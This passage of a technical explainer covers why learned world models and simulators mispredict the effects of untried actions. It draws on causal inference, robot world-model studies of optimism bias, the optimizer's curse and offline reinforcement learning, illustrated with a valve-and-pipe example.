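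| Model | Peak pressure in a slow opening (400 in the log) | Peak pressure in a fast opening (none in the log) |
|---|---|---|
| A, without a pressure wave | 10 bar | 14 bar |
| B, with a pressure wave | 10 bar | 20 bar |

Each slow opening is equally probable under A and B, so even four million of them would not change the odds between A and B. The engineers prefer A because they consider a wave unlikely in so short a pipe, a judgment that is not based on the log.

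A shop that sells out has a similar problem. The manager learns that customers bought everything on the shelf, but not whether they would have bought more. If the simulator estimates each combination of situation and action separately, refitting it to each week's sales doesn't help, because its estimate for a larger order stays the same even after demand has changed. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in. At the plant, corrosion could make fast openings more dangerous without changing how the pipe responds to slow ones, and such a simulator would keep predicting the old rupture rate for fast openings.

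### When each situation has only one action

Xu and colleagues, whose robot world models often predicted success for movements that failed, give a short proof of how a predictor can fit its data without learning what actions do. Suppose each record contains a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose also that the action always followed a fixed rule, so that $a_i=\pi(x_i)$. Take any predictor $f(x,a)$ and use it to define another that has no input for the action:

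$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$$

On every record, $h(x_i)=f(x_i,a_i)$. The two predictors therefore make exactly the same errors on the data.

The rule was always to open the valve slowly, so a predictor that represents the effect of speed correctly would get the same score on the log as one that gives the same answer for every speed. That score would give an engineer no reason to prefer the correct predictor.

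The proof doesn't show that a trained network will ignore actions. As Xu and colleagues point out, a network may use what it has learned from related situations, and training methods that favour some solutions over others can also help. The proof's assumption fails if people sometimes act differently in the same situation.

A second result shows what such differences add. Suppose the data contain a pair of records from the same situation, in which one action succeeded and another failed. A predictor that ignores actions has to give both the same probability of success, p. Under the usual logistic penalty, it loses $-\log p$ on the success and $-\log(1-p)$ on the failure. The best it can do is to set p to 1/2, for a total of $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action could give the successful one a 90% chance and the failed one 10%, and lose only about 0.21. If m such pairs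 occur among n records, no predictor that ignores actions can have an average loss below

$$\frac{2m}{n}\log 2$$

Training on such pairs therefore rewards a predictor for distinguishing the two actions. Xu and colleagues add that identical situations are an idealisation, especially on real robots, where it is hard to restore the starting position exactly. The pairs also provide no direct evidence about a third action. A predictor trained on a log of slow and medium openings, some of which burst the pipe, would learn that speed matters but might still be wrong about fast openings.

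### Observation and intervention

Predictions from a log can be wrong even when the log contains every action. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, explain this with structural causal models, in which an equation for each variable determines its value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces that variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

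In one example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most of the resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors usually respond to high blood pressure by prescribing a drug, which helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The patients who take the drug do well mainly because most of them are resistant.

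In that case, a record of who was resistant would reveal the problem. Another of their examples has no such clue. Its patients fall into four equal groups: those who take a treatment and recover, those who take it and don't recover, those who recover without it, and those who neither take it nor recover. Two causal models predict exactly these records. In one, the treatment does nothing, so half the patients would recover if everyone took it. In the other, it would cure everyone in the last group, who never take it, so three-quarters would recover.

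Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every structural causal model, another one predicts the same observations but a different result for some intervention. Their causal hierarchy theorem also covers counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. Even complete knowledge of what every intervention would do almost always leaves some of these questions open. "Almost always" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. More observations or computing power would not settle the open questions about interventions or counterfactuals.

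*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems in which the information about interventions missing from even unlimited observations grows with the square of the system's size. It offers this as one reason why training a model to predict observations doesn't necessarily make it good at predicting interventions, though the result concerns worst cases. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) applies the same idea to systems with no randomness, where two models can fit an individual's entire history equally well and still predict different results for an intervention.

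The plant's log contains no fast openings. The hospital has records of both choices, but its doctors chose for reasons connected with survival. Either problem can leave an action's effect unknown. However, Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that causal inference is still possible under their theorem, which shows that observations have to be combined with something else, such as a diagram of what affects what. If scientists already know the mechanisms, as they do in parts of physics, they can simulate the intervention.

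### A mechanism that holds across the range

Simulating an intervention this way assumes that mechanisms are invariant, meaning that changing one part of a system doesn't change the rules for the other parts. Under this assumption, records of slow openings can support a precise prediction about fast ones.

For example, suppose the liquid arrives either cold or hot, and the plant has no thermometer. Engineers know from tests elsewhere that a slow opening produces a peak of 10 bar with cold liquid and 12 bar with hot, while a fast opening produces 14 and 22 bar. If q is the share of hot deliveries and $\theta$ the known peak pressures, the average peak for an action a is

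$$m(a)=(1-q)\,\theta(a,\text{cold})+q\,\theta(a,\text{hot})$$

The average for slow openings in the log is 10.5 bar, so a quarter of deliveries must be hot. The average for fast openings should therefore be 16 bar, although nobody has made one at this plant. If slow openings produced 10 bar whatever the temperature, the log wouldn't reveal the share of hot deliveries, and the average for fast openings could be anything from 14 to 22 bar. Parikh and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, which requires the outcomes of the covered actions to differ enough across the hidden possibilities to determine how common each possibility is.

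Only the value of q came from the log. The pressures for fast openings came from the equations, so the prediction is only as good as the reasons for thinking the equations hold at high speed in this pipe. A good fit to the log is not one of those reasons. For instance, flow can change from smooth to turbulent as liquid moves faster, and friction then follows a different rule, so a coefficient that is exactly right for smooth flow may be wrong for turbulent flow.

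A mechanism that holds across the range helps most with the milder kinds of untried action. For a slow opening on an unusually cold morning, the operator can put the new temperature into the equations. New combinations of actions require an assumption about how the parts of the system interact. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) shows when experiments on some combinations determine the outcomes of others, assuming the system's probability distribution splits into separate factors.

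Suppose the valve affects only the inlet pipe, which fails once in 1,000 slow openings, and the backup pump affects only the outlet pipe, which fails once in 500 runs. If the two pipes fail independently, the chance that both survive when the operator uses the valve and pump together is $0.999\times0.998$, or about 99.7%. But if the valve and pump both feed the same pipe, records of each used alone don't determine how often that pipe fails when they are used together.

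An untried action may have effects that other actions have already produced. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) examines actions that affect an outcome only through some intermediate quantity. Predictions can carry over to a new action if it keeps that quantity within the range the data cover. Otherwise, they need a further assumption about what happens outside that range. For example, valve speed might affect the pipe only through pressure, and pump surges might often have raised the pressure to 14 bar. The records of those surges are then relevant if model A is right that a fast opening would also produce 14 bar, but they don't help if model B is right that it would produce 20 bar. The operator therefore still has to know how much pressure a fast opening would cause.

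Knowing the mechanism no longer helps when the action introduces a cause that the equations leave out. For example, flow equations can't predict that a new solvent will damage the seals. A chemist who has tested the solvent on the same seal material could add this effect, but that would be new knowledge about a different mechanism.

### Varying the actions on purpose

If the mechanism is in doubt, operators can gather data on more actions. How they choose those actions matters as much as how many they try. Suppose they had made fast openings on 90% of cool days but only 10% of hot ones. Cool and hot days are equally common, and a fast opening produces 12 bar on a cool day and 20 bar on a hot one. Fast openings would average 16 bar if operators made them every day, but the recorded ones average 12.8 bar because 90% of them took place on cool days.

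Parikh and colleagues give a formula for this bias. If P is the probability of choosing the action, given what the records showed at the time, and M is the average outcome it would then produce, the bias is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(P,M)}{\mathbb E[P]}$$

For the valve this comes to −3.2 bar. If the log includes the temperature, engineers can correct the bias by dividing each outcome by the probability of the choice, which gives each hot-day opening nine times the weight of a cool-day one. They can't do this if the operators acted on an unrecorded hunch. Choosing the speed at random avoids the problem, because P is then the same every day.

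Gaggar and colleagues tested whether more varied training data improves learned world models. They trained a predictor on each of three datasets of 100,000 interactions: a uniform sweep of the robot's workspace, expert demonstrations, and demonstrations with random noise added to each action. The two predictors trained on demonstrations were about equally accurate at predicting the states that followed. But the one trained with noise was about 16% more accurate at predicting the effect of a changed action when the robot pushed a cube, and about 48% more accurate when it inserted a peg. The uniform sweep gave the worst results on both measures, perhaps because it spread the data too thinly. The researchers tested only small changes to actions in simulation, so the results don't show that noise would help with much larger changes.

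More varied data don't automatically identify a cause. In their review of laboratory robots, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish measuring in new places, which can improve coverage, from changing the thing under study. They argue that even such changes test causal explanations only if the experiment has suitable controls. For example, if the valve sticks during a fast trial, the operator may record the effect of a much slower opening than she ordered.

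Trying a doubtful action risks a loss, and Parikh and colleagues prove that nobody can avoid this risk entirely. If a change affects only actions the current plan never uses, no analysis of the records can detect it unless someone departs from the plan. If the chance of making at least one such departure is 10%, any detection method can report a change at most 10 percentage points more often when there is one than when there isn't. When nothing has changed and the untried action is worse, each departure causes a loss.

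Departing from usual practice is also unnecessary if the known mechanism already determines the best action. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, Parikh and colleagues found that extra data improved results by at most a few percent when wrong orders cost little. When wrong orders cost a lot and demand had changed at many machines, limited randomised experiments did best in most scenarios.

The valve's operator can learn about new situations and combinations by deliberately varying the conditions, such as opening the valve slowly in different weather or running the pump during some of the slow openings. But there are soon too many combinations to try, since ten controls with two settings each have 1,024. Varying one control at a time would never reveal that two of them are dangerous together.

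Varying past actions is not enough when the untried action is larger or smaller than any already tried. If the operator varies the speed only among slow openings, she learns how pressure depends on speed in that range, where A and B may both be correct. She learns even less about a new solvent by varying the old actions.

### Trials part of the way

The operator could approach the fast opening in stages, at half speed, then three-quarters, then nine-tenths. Each trial supports a prediction about the next if pressure changes smoothly with speed. In the simplest version of this assumption, which Parikh and colleagues also use, the difference between two average outcomes is at most a constant L times the distance between the actions:

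$$|m(a)-m(a')|\le L\,|a-a'|$$

If full speed is 1 and the engineers are sure that L is at most 20 bar, a reading of 12 bar at half speed shows only that the pressure at full speed is between 2 and 22 bar, which excludes neither model's prediction. A reading of 13.6 bar at nine-tenths speed narrows the range to between 11.6 and 15.6 bar, which rules out B's prediction of 20 bar.

The weak point is L, because readings at lower speeds can show that the pressure has risen slowly so far, but not that it will keep doing so. The assumption fails if the pressure jumps, for example because a wave forms only above 95% of full speed. Xu and colleagues found a similar jump in failures when they weakened a simulated robot's grip in stages. None of 56 attempts failed at a severity of 0.4, but 40 of 56 failed at 0.6, so tests that stopped at 0.4 would have given no warning.

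Staged trials are most useful when the untried action differs from past ones in magnitude, though each stage is itself slightly untried and has its own risk. They also help when the action combines familiar ones in a new way, since the operator can start with the pump and the valve both at low flow. If the action is familiar but the morning is colder than before, she may only have to wait for the weather to change gradually.

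Data on other actions help least when the untried action introduces a new cause, such as a solvent that has never been used before. Starting with a weak solution is sensible, but the earlier records include no use of the solvent, so they don't show what concentration is safe. The damage may also depend on time rather than concentration. If the solvent takes six months to eat through a seal, a week of trials at any strength would not reveal the problem.

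### How small errors add up

These assumptions are seldom exactly right, and a small error at each step can matter a great deal if the hazard is rare. To see how much, let the total variation distance between two distributions be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\max_E |P(E)-Q(E)|$$

Suppose that at every state along the way, the simulator's distribution for the next state is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Imagine running the plant and the simulator side by side from the same starting state. One can then draw their next states together in such a way that they are identical with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they are identical, the same is true of the next step, and so on. The chance that the two courses of events have separated at some point in H steps is therefore at most

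$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\le H\varepsilon$$

If they never separate, the hazard occurs either in both or in neither. So the two probabilities of the hazard can differ by no more than the chance of separation:

$$|P_{\text{real}}(\text{hazard})-P_{\text{sim}}(\text{hazard})|\le H\varepsilon$$

For a fast opening that takes 100 steps to simulate, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 in 10,000 requires an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million. The 400 slow openings, at 100 steps each, contain 40,000 recorded steps. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per step has about a 96% chance of never appearing in them.

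*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that the usual bounds of this kind are often much too loose, and derives one that grows more slowly than the error in each step. The improvement is large when errors are large. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1% and 100 steps, $H\varepsilon$ is 100%, but the chance of separation is at most 63%. The improvement is negligible for rare hazards. If the real chance of a rupture is one in a million at each step and the simulated chance is zero, the total error over 100 steps is 0.99995 in 10,000, compared with an $H\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000.

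The simulator also has to be this accurate at the states the untried action reaches. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states a more detailed result, the simulation lemma, which adds up the error at each step, averaged over the states that the chosen course of action reaches. Model A could be accurate to one in a million at every state in the log and still miss a 5% chance of rupture at the one step where a fast opening sets off a wave. The average error measured on the log would not include this mistake, because the slow openings never reached that state.

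The lemma also shows that some errors are harmless, because an error matters only as far as it changes the probability of the hazard from the next state onwards. If a simulator predicts a pressure of exactly 14.00 bar and the real pressure is always 14.01, the total variation distance between the two predictions is 1, the largest possible. Yet the difference hardly affects the chance of a rupture in a pipe that can withstand 30 bar. An engineer who can show that the simulated pressure is never wrong by more than 10 bar doesn't need an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million to conclude that this pipe will hold. But to show this, she needs good reason to think that nothing in a fast opening, such as a wave, could add more than 10 bar.

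## How learned world models err about actions outside their data

The plant's operator would risk the pipe by testing a prediction about a fast opening. Robot researchers can test predictions more freely because a dropped cup does little harm. They take a movement that worked, alter it so that it fails, and see whether a learned world model predicts the failure. In many of these tests, the model predicts success instead.

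### Predicting success for actions that should fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this tendency optimism bias. They start from a recorded movement that succeeded and alter it in one of six ways. The gripper may squeeze too weakly, for example, let go too early or overshoot the object. The starting image stays the same. They then measure the optimism rate, the share of failing actions for which the model shows a successful outcome:

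$$\text{optimism rate}=P(\text{model predicts success}\mid\text{action fails})$$

The rate ranged from about 13% to 87% across 12 versions of robot and video-generating models. Some models received the altered movement as motor commands and others as a description in words. Those given words generally did better, perhaps because a sentence describing a failure is a stronger hint than a few changed numbers in a command.

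Further training on ordinary robot work didn't lower the optimism rate. For the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo, extra training on recordings of a humanoid robot raised the share of normal tasks completed in its predictions from 14% to 92%, but also raised the optimism rate from 51% to 77%. The larger version, with seven times as many parameters, had an optimism rate of 87% with and without the extra training.

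Yang and colleagues think the cause is that robot recordings consist mostly of successes. They suggest that a model's prediction combines what usually follows from a scene with a weaker adjustment for the action:

$$p(\text{video}\mid\text{scene, action})\ \propto\ p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video}\mid\text{scene})\times p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video}\mid\text{scene, action})$$

Suppose the scene alone favours success by 50 to 1, because nearly every recording of a gripper near a cup ends with the cup lifted. If a weak grip favours failure by 10 to 1, it lowers the combined odds of success to 5 to 1, which is not enough to make the model predict failure.

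These rates have some weaknesses as evidence. AI models judged the videos and agreed with human experts a little more than 85% of the time, so small differences between world models mean little. A world model can also get a low optimism rate by generating videos too poor to show a recognisable success, and Yang and colleagues warn about this for the model with the best score. Most importantly, Yang and colleagues used basic physics to decide that an altered movement would fail and did not carry it out.

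Xu and colleagues later applied the same six kinds of alteration to a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO-Goal and ran every altered movement. Only 484 of the 1,680 failed, and even at the strongest setting only 158 of 336 did. Their alterations may have been milder than those in the earlier study, but the result shows that it matters to run the movements, because a model that predicts success for a clumsy one may be right.

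### Training on failures that really happened

Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and gives each course of action a value, with higher values for predicted success. They counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. For LIBERO, they used a physics simulator in place of the real world to determine which movements failed.

Researchers first trained the model further on LIBERO's official data to make later comparisons fair. The model then predicted success for about 80% of the failing movements. Besides leaning towards high values in general, it hardly distinguished failing movements from successful ones. Its average value was 0.605 for movements that succeeded and 0.602 for those that failed.

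A standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and this model scored 0.495.

The researchers then added 242 failed and 580 successful altered movements to the training data, without changing the model's design or training objective. On new alterations, the optimism rate fell to 30% and the AUROC rose to 0.743. The false alarm rate, the share of successful movements for which the model predicted failure, rose from 31% to 38%.

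These numbers show how much evidence a predicted success provides. Before the extra training, the model predicted success for 69% of the movements that succeeded and 80% of those that failed, so the likelihood ratio was

$$\frac{P(\text{predicts success}\mid\text{succeeds})}{P(\text{predicts success}\mid\text{fails})}=\frac{0.69}{0.80}\approx 0.87$$

Before the training, someone who gave success even odds should have lowered her probability slightly, to 46%, when the model predicted success. After the training, the likelihood ratio was about 2.1, so the same prediction should have raised her probability to 67%. That is an improvement, but still weak support for trying a dangerous action.

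The gain varied between training runs and kinds of failure. Three more runs gave optimism rates of 38% to 43%, so 30% is at the favourable end. The model became much better at recognising a weak grip or an early release, but no better at recognising an overshoot or a shaky contact. For a tilted wrist, it caught more failures, but its false alarm rate rose from 35% to 68%, as though it had partly learned to treat any tilt as a failure.

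Xu and colleagues also removed one kind of alteration at a time from the training data and tested the model on failures of that kind. When they removed early releases, the optimism rate on one group of early releases still fell, from 89% to 42% in one training run and to 56% in another. When they removed wrist tilts, the rate fell from 83% to 75% on one group of wrist tilts but rose from 58% to 70% on another. Training on some kinds of failure therefore didn't reliably help the model predict a different kind.

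### Why a lower optimism rate can mislead

A model that predicts failure for everything has an optimism rate of zero and is useless. Something close to this happened when the researchers tested whether the improvement carried over to other groups of LIBERO tasks, for which they had added no altered movements to the training data:

| Group of tasks | Optimism rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
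|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80%, 30% | 0.495, 0.743 | 31%, 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64%, 48% | 0.522, 0.629 | 36%, 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54%, 37% | 0.466, 0.587 | 57%, 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 0.483, 0.493 | 99%, 99% |

Discrimination improved somewhat on the Spatial and Object tasks. On LIBERO-10 the model gave almost every movement a low value, including nearly all of those that succeeded, which is why its optimism rate looks excellent. The values may be low because the value a success should receive shrinks by 1% for each remaining step, so it drops below 0.5 when the success is about 70 steps away. That would not explain why the AUROC, which doesn't depend on where the cut-off is, was also near chance.

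Xu and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by labelling all the altered movements in the training data as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model had an optimism rate of 10% on the failures in its training data, compared with 17% for the properly trained model. But its average value for successful movements was only 0.15. On new movements, the gap between its average values for successes and failures was 0.10, compared with 0.28 for the properly trained model.

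The kind of failure in the training data also mattered. A separate comparison used one model trained on 140 failures by the robot's own control policy and another trained on 140 failed alterations of successful demonstrations. Training on the policy's failures lowered the optimism rate by 12 percentage points, but mostly by lowering the values of good and bad movements together, which left a gap of only 0.014 between them. Training on the altered demonstrations gave a gap of 0.124. This fits the earlier result that a predictor can ignore actions if its data contain only one action in each situation. However, the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the starting situation that altered and successful demonstrations share may not fully explain the result.

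### The same test on a physical arm

In a test outside simulation, the researchers had a robot arm move a cup. They trained a video-predicting model on 90 altered movements that had failed on the arm, 24 altered movements that had succeeded, and 31 ordinary successes. They trained a comparison model on only the ordinary successes. They tested both models on 30 failing movements from demonstrations that neither had trained on.

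This model doesn't produce a value, so they compared its final predicted image with recorded images of a success and a failure from the same starting point. Let $d$ be the distance between two images in compressed form, $\hat z$ the predicted image, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ the recorded success and failure. The score for an action is

$$s=d(\hat z,z^-)-d(\hat z,z^+)$$

A positive score means the prediction looks more like the success. By this measure, the comparison model predicted success for 27 of the 30 failing movements (90%), and the model trained on failures did so for 10 (33%).

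The score seems to exaggerate optimism. Three volunteers watched some of the predicted videos without knowing which model had made them. For 15 failing movements, most of the volunteers saw a success in 8 videos from a model trained only on successes, whereas the score counted 13. For the model trained on failures, they saw none and the score counted 6. Both counts were lower for the model trained on failures, but they differed on how common the mistake was. The score also requires a recording of the failure, so nobody can calculate it for an untried action.

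Xu and colleagues state several other limits. The physical tests covered two objects on one robot and didn't show that training on the cup helps with picking up a cube. The model trained on failures also had more training recordings than the comparison model. In the LIBERO tests, only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the official training data, so most of the starting situations were familiar.

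Better predictions didn't necessarily improve the robot's performance, either. In another simulated kitchen, one version opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts after training on failed grasps, down from 28 of 30. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value didn't help by a statistically significant amount.

### Accurate states and inaccurate effects

The outcome of a whole task is a coarse test. Gaggar and colleagues measure something finer: whether a model correctly predicts how much difference a small change to an action makes. They run an action and a slightly altered version from the same state. If $\Delta_i$ is the real difference between the two results in trial $i$ and $\hat\Delta_i$ is the predicted difference, their action-perturbation measure, AP, is an average of the relative errors that gives more weight to larger real effects. It simplifies to

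$$\text{AP}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}$$

A score of 0 means every predicted difference is exactly right. A model that predicts no difference when the action changes scores 1, and a model that scores above 1 is less accurate than that.

For example, suppose opening the valve faster really raises the peak pressure from 10 to 14 bar. A simulator that predicts 12 and 16 bar is 2 bar too high at both speeds, but gets the effect of speed right and scores 0. A simulator that predicts 10 bar at either speed is exactly right for slow openings and scores 1. One that predicts 10 and 20 bar is also exactly right for slow openings, but scores 1.5.

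Learned models can make this kind of mistake too. In the peg task described earlier, the model trained on pure expert demonstrations and the one trained with added noise both predicted the next state with an average error of 0.025, but their AP scores were 0.89 and 0.65, respectively. For predictions five steps ahead, the scores were 1.39 and 0.75, so the model trained on pure demonstrations did worse than it would have by ignoring the changed action.

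Training with noise didn't always help. When the robot pushed a cube, the model trained with noise had the worse AP score ten steps ahead at every size of change tested, and its score was usually above 1.2. The AP score is hard to use outside a simulator, because each alternative has to start from exactly the same state.

### Planning with and without feedback

If predictions drift away from the real course of events, it should help to look at the world between actions. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner tried many sequences of actions in a learned world model and chose the one whose predicted states came closest to an image of the finished task. In one condition it saw only the first real image and then planned from its own predictions. In the other it carried out one step, observed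 the result and planned again. The results also depended on how many steps each rollout covered:

| | Rollouts of 5 steps | Rollouts of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 23% of attempts succeeded | 36% |
| With feedback | 30% | 52% |

Feedback helped in both cases, but more when the rollouts were long. An expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish these tasks, so a rollout of 5 steps usually stopped well before the goal. The planner succeeded in 76% of attempts when it instead aimed at intermediate goals 5 steps ahead, but those goals came from an expert's solution, which would not be available in normal use.

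Some of the failures occur even when predictions are exact. The researchers replaced the learned model with the physics simulator, which predicted every outcome exactly. With 5-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% for targets 5 steps away to 41% for targets 20 steps away. The learned model did about as well at 20 steps, with 40%. A good first move sometimes takes the gripper away from its target, and a short rollout ends before the benefit appears. Making the learned predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't let the planner aim any further ahead.

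The operator could make the same mistake with a perfect simulator. If a pressure wave takes three seconds to reach a weak bend and she simulates only two, she will see no rupture there, and every simulated pressure will be correct.

Alrasheed and colleagues also let a trained control policy propose eight actions at each step and used the world model to choose among them. Success rose from 65% to 77% on the main tasks, and from 25% to 49% on close variants that the model hadn't trained on. An untrained predictor in the same role did worse than the policy alone, so the gain came from what the model had learned about the effects of actions. On tasks with new objects or new kinds of motion, success stayed near zero with or without the world model. The policy proposed few useful actions on those tasks, so the results show little about how well the model would have judged good ones.

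### Failures that an average hides

Most tests of world models report an average error over ordinary situations, which can hide severe errors in a few of them. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for such situations. They allowed only starting conditions and actions that the environment would normally accept, so the failures they found didn't depend on doctored images or impossible states.

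In one simulated task, an agent moves between two rooms. When only its starting position was changed, to another legal one, the model's error in predicting where the agent would go rose from 13 to 89 pixels. An average can hide such a failure. If one start in 1,000 had an error of 89 pixels and the rest had errors of 13, the average would be about 13.1.

Random testing often misses these cases too. For a task in which an agent pushes a block to a goal, the researchers listed 12,016 valid arrangements of agent, block and goal. With 64 tries per run, random search found an arrangement where the model's error exceeded a high threshold in only 11% of runs. The researchers' own search method, which tries variations on the worst arrangements found so far, succeeded in 55%. A standard optimisation method succeeded in 41%, and the difference between it and the researchers' method could be chance.

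A search for the worst case partly selects unlucky runs, because the measured error varies randomly from run to run. Shi and colleagues therefore used new random numbers to retest the arrangements the search had found, and tested neighbouring arrangements as well. In one set of tests, the average error was 1.25 around the worst arrangements and 0.55 around randomly chosen ones. The model was unreliable in whole regions, not just on a few unlucky runs. They didn't estimate how often a robot would enter such a region in ordinary use.

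### The best-looking action

Searching for the best action has the same problem in reverse. Suppose the operator simulates 20 ways of running the valve and picks the one with the highest predicted output. Each prediction is the true value plus an error:

$$\hat v_i=v_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Even if the errors average zero, the errors of the winners don't, because a lucky error helps an action win. If all 20 actions are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the winner's expected error is

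$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{i\le n}\varepsilon_i\Big]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution, $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability and n is the number of actions. For 20 actions this comes to about 1.9, so the winner looks 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. With 2 actions the figure is about 0.6, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. A more thorough search therefore makes the disappointment larger, unless it also finds actions that are truly better.

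If the errors come only from running too few rollouts, the operator can remove the bias by rerunning the winning action with fresh random numbers, as Shi and colleagues did with the worst cases. Rerunning doesn't remove model error, because every new rollout repeats it. An error that all 20 actions share makes every prediction wrong by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which action wins.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006 and proposed a Bayesian correction. Before looking at the simulation, the operator judges that the true values of such actions are scattered around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. She also judges how large the error of each prediction tends to be, $\sigma_i$. If both are normally distributed and the errors are independent, her corrected estimate is

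$$\mathbb E[v_i\mid\hat v_i]=\alpha_i\hat v_i+(1-\alpha_i)\mu,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}$$

The less reliable the prediction, the more the correction pulls it towards the mean. Suppose changes to the schedule make no difference to output on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The simulator predicts a 5% gain from a slight change to the usual slow opening, with a typical error of 2 points, and a 10% gain from a fast opening, with a typical error of 8. The corrected gains are 4% and 2%, so the slight change is now the better choice. Predictions for untried actions usually have the largest errors, so without the correction those actions are more likely to be ranked first by luck.

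The operator must supply $\tau$ and $\sigma_i$ for the correction, and she can't estimate the typical error for fast openings from the log because it contains none. If she overestimates that error, she will pass over an excellent action. The formula also assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. The robot models tended to overpredict success, so she would also have to subtract the average error, which she can estimate only from actions whose real outcomes she knows.

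### What caution gives up

Researchers have studied the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of records. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that an optimiser selects the actions for which a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. Training includes no new trials that could correct these errors.

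The simplest precaution is to stay close to the recorded actions. In 2019, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues trained a model of which actions the data contained and let the policy choose only among similar ones. A valve controller trained this way on records of only slow openings would never open the valve fast. It would avoid the simulator's worst errors by giving up untried actions.

In 2020, Aviral Kumar and colleagues let the policy choose actions outside the data, but trained the value estimates to be low for actions that the policy favoured and the data didn't support. This guards against overestimating untried actions, but it also undervalues good actions missing from the data. Someone also has to choose how strongly to lower the estimates.

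Two other methods from 2020 put the caution into the world model. Tianhe Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$ that grows with the model's estimated uncertainty $u$ about a state and action:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Rahul Kidambi and colleagues instead end the episode with a poor reward whenever a plan enters unfamiliar territory. This rules out every plan that passes through such territory, even if it does so briefly and leads to a much better outcome. The penalty rules out less, but both methods depend on recognising what is unfamiliar. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. If the engineers fitted five versions of model A, which has no pressure wave, all five might predict 14 bar for a fast opening. The penalty would then be close to zero, although model B predicts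 20 bar.

Younger's own planner uses a value estimate that never consults actions outside the data. It leans towards the better actions in the records by counting some errors more heavily than others. With $y$ for the amount by which a recorded action's estimated value exceeds the current estimate for its state, the penalty is

$$L(y)=\begin{cases}0.7\,y^2 & \text{if } y\ge 0\\ 0.3\,y^2 & \text{if } y<0\end{cases}$$

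This estimate gives no credit for actions better than any in the records. But it applies only beyond the end of each rollout, and the rollout itself can still include untried actions. Within the rollout, the planner relies on a learned model to keep its distance from hazards, so the plan is safe only to the extent that the model is right. Younger also assumes that the data contain some safety violations as well as safe steps, but the plant's log contains no ruptures.

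Xu and colleagues point out that making cautious decisions and telling good actions from bad ones are different aims. A cautious method may give fast openings a low score because the log contains none, whether or not they would burst the pipe. The operator may be wise to avoid fast openings, but the low score doesn't predict that the pipe will burst.

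## Checking simulated outcomes against real ones

A planner may give an action a low score because the action is dangerous, or only because the records don't contain it. To find out which, someone has to carry out the action and compare the result with the prediction. In a paired trial, researchers take the same action from the same starting situation twice, once in simulation and once for real. To test a half-speed valve opening this way, the operator would set the simulator to that morning's temperature and flow, write down the pressure it predicts, and then open the real valve at half speed.

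A researcher should write down the prediction before reading the gauge, because otherwise she might adjust the simulator until the two matched. In their review of laboratory robots, Xu and colleagues distinguish the conditions a researcher orders from those the equipment produces and those the instruments record. The distinction matters because a faulty gauge could make a correct prediction look wrong. The test of success also needs care, since a robot can make every movement needed to wash a cup without getting it clean, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*.

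### What a paired trial can test

Paired trials can test several properties of a simulator:

- Ranking: whether the options that do best in simulation also do best in reality.
- Calibration: whether the predicted probabilities agree with the observed frequencies.
- Outcome preservation: whether each simulated run ends in the same success or failure as its real partner.
- Sufficiency for a safety decision: whether the prediction contains the facts on which the decision depends.

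A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Researchers often report the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates. With $x_i$ for the predicted rate of option $i$, $y_i$ for its real rate and a bar for an average, it is

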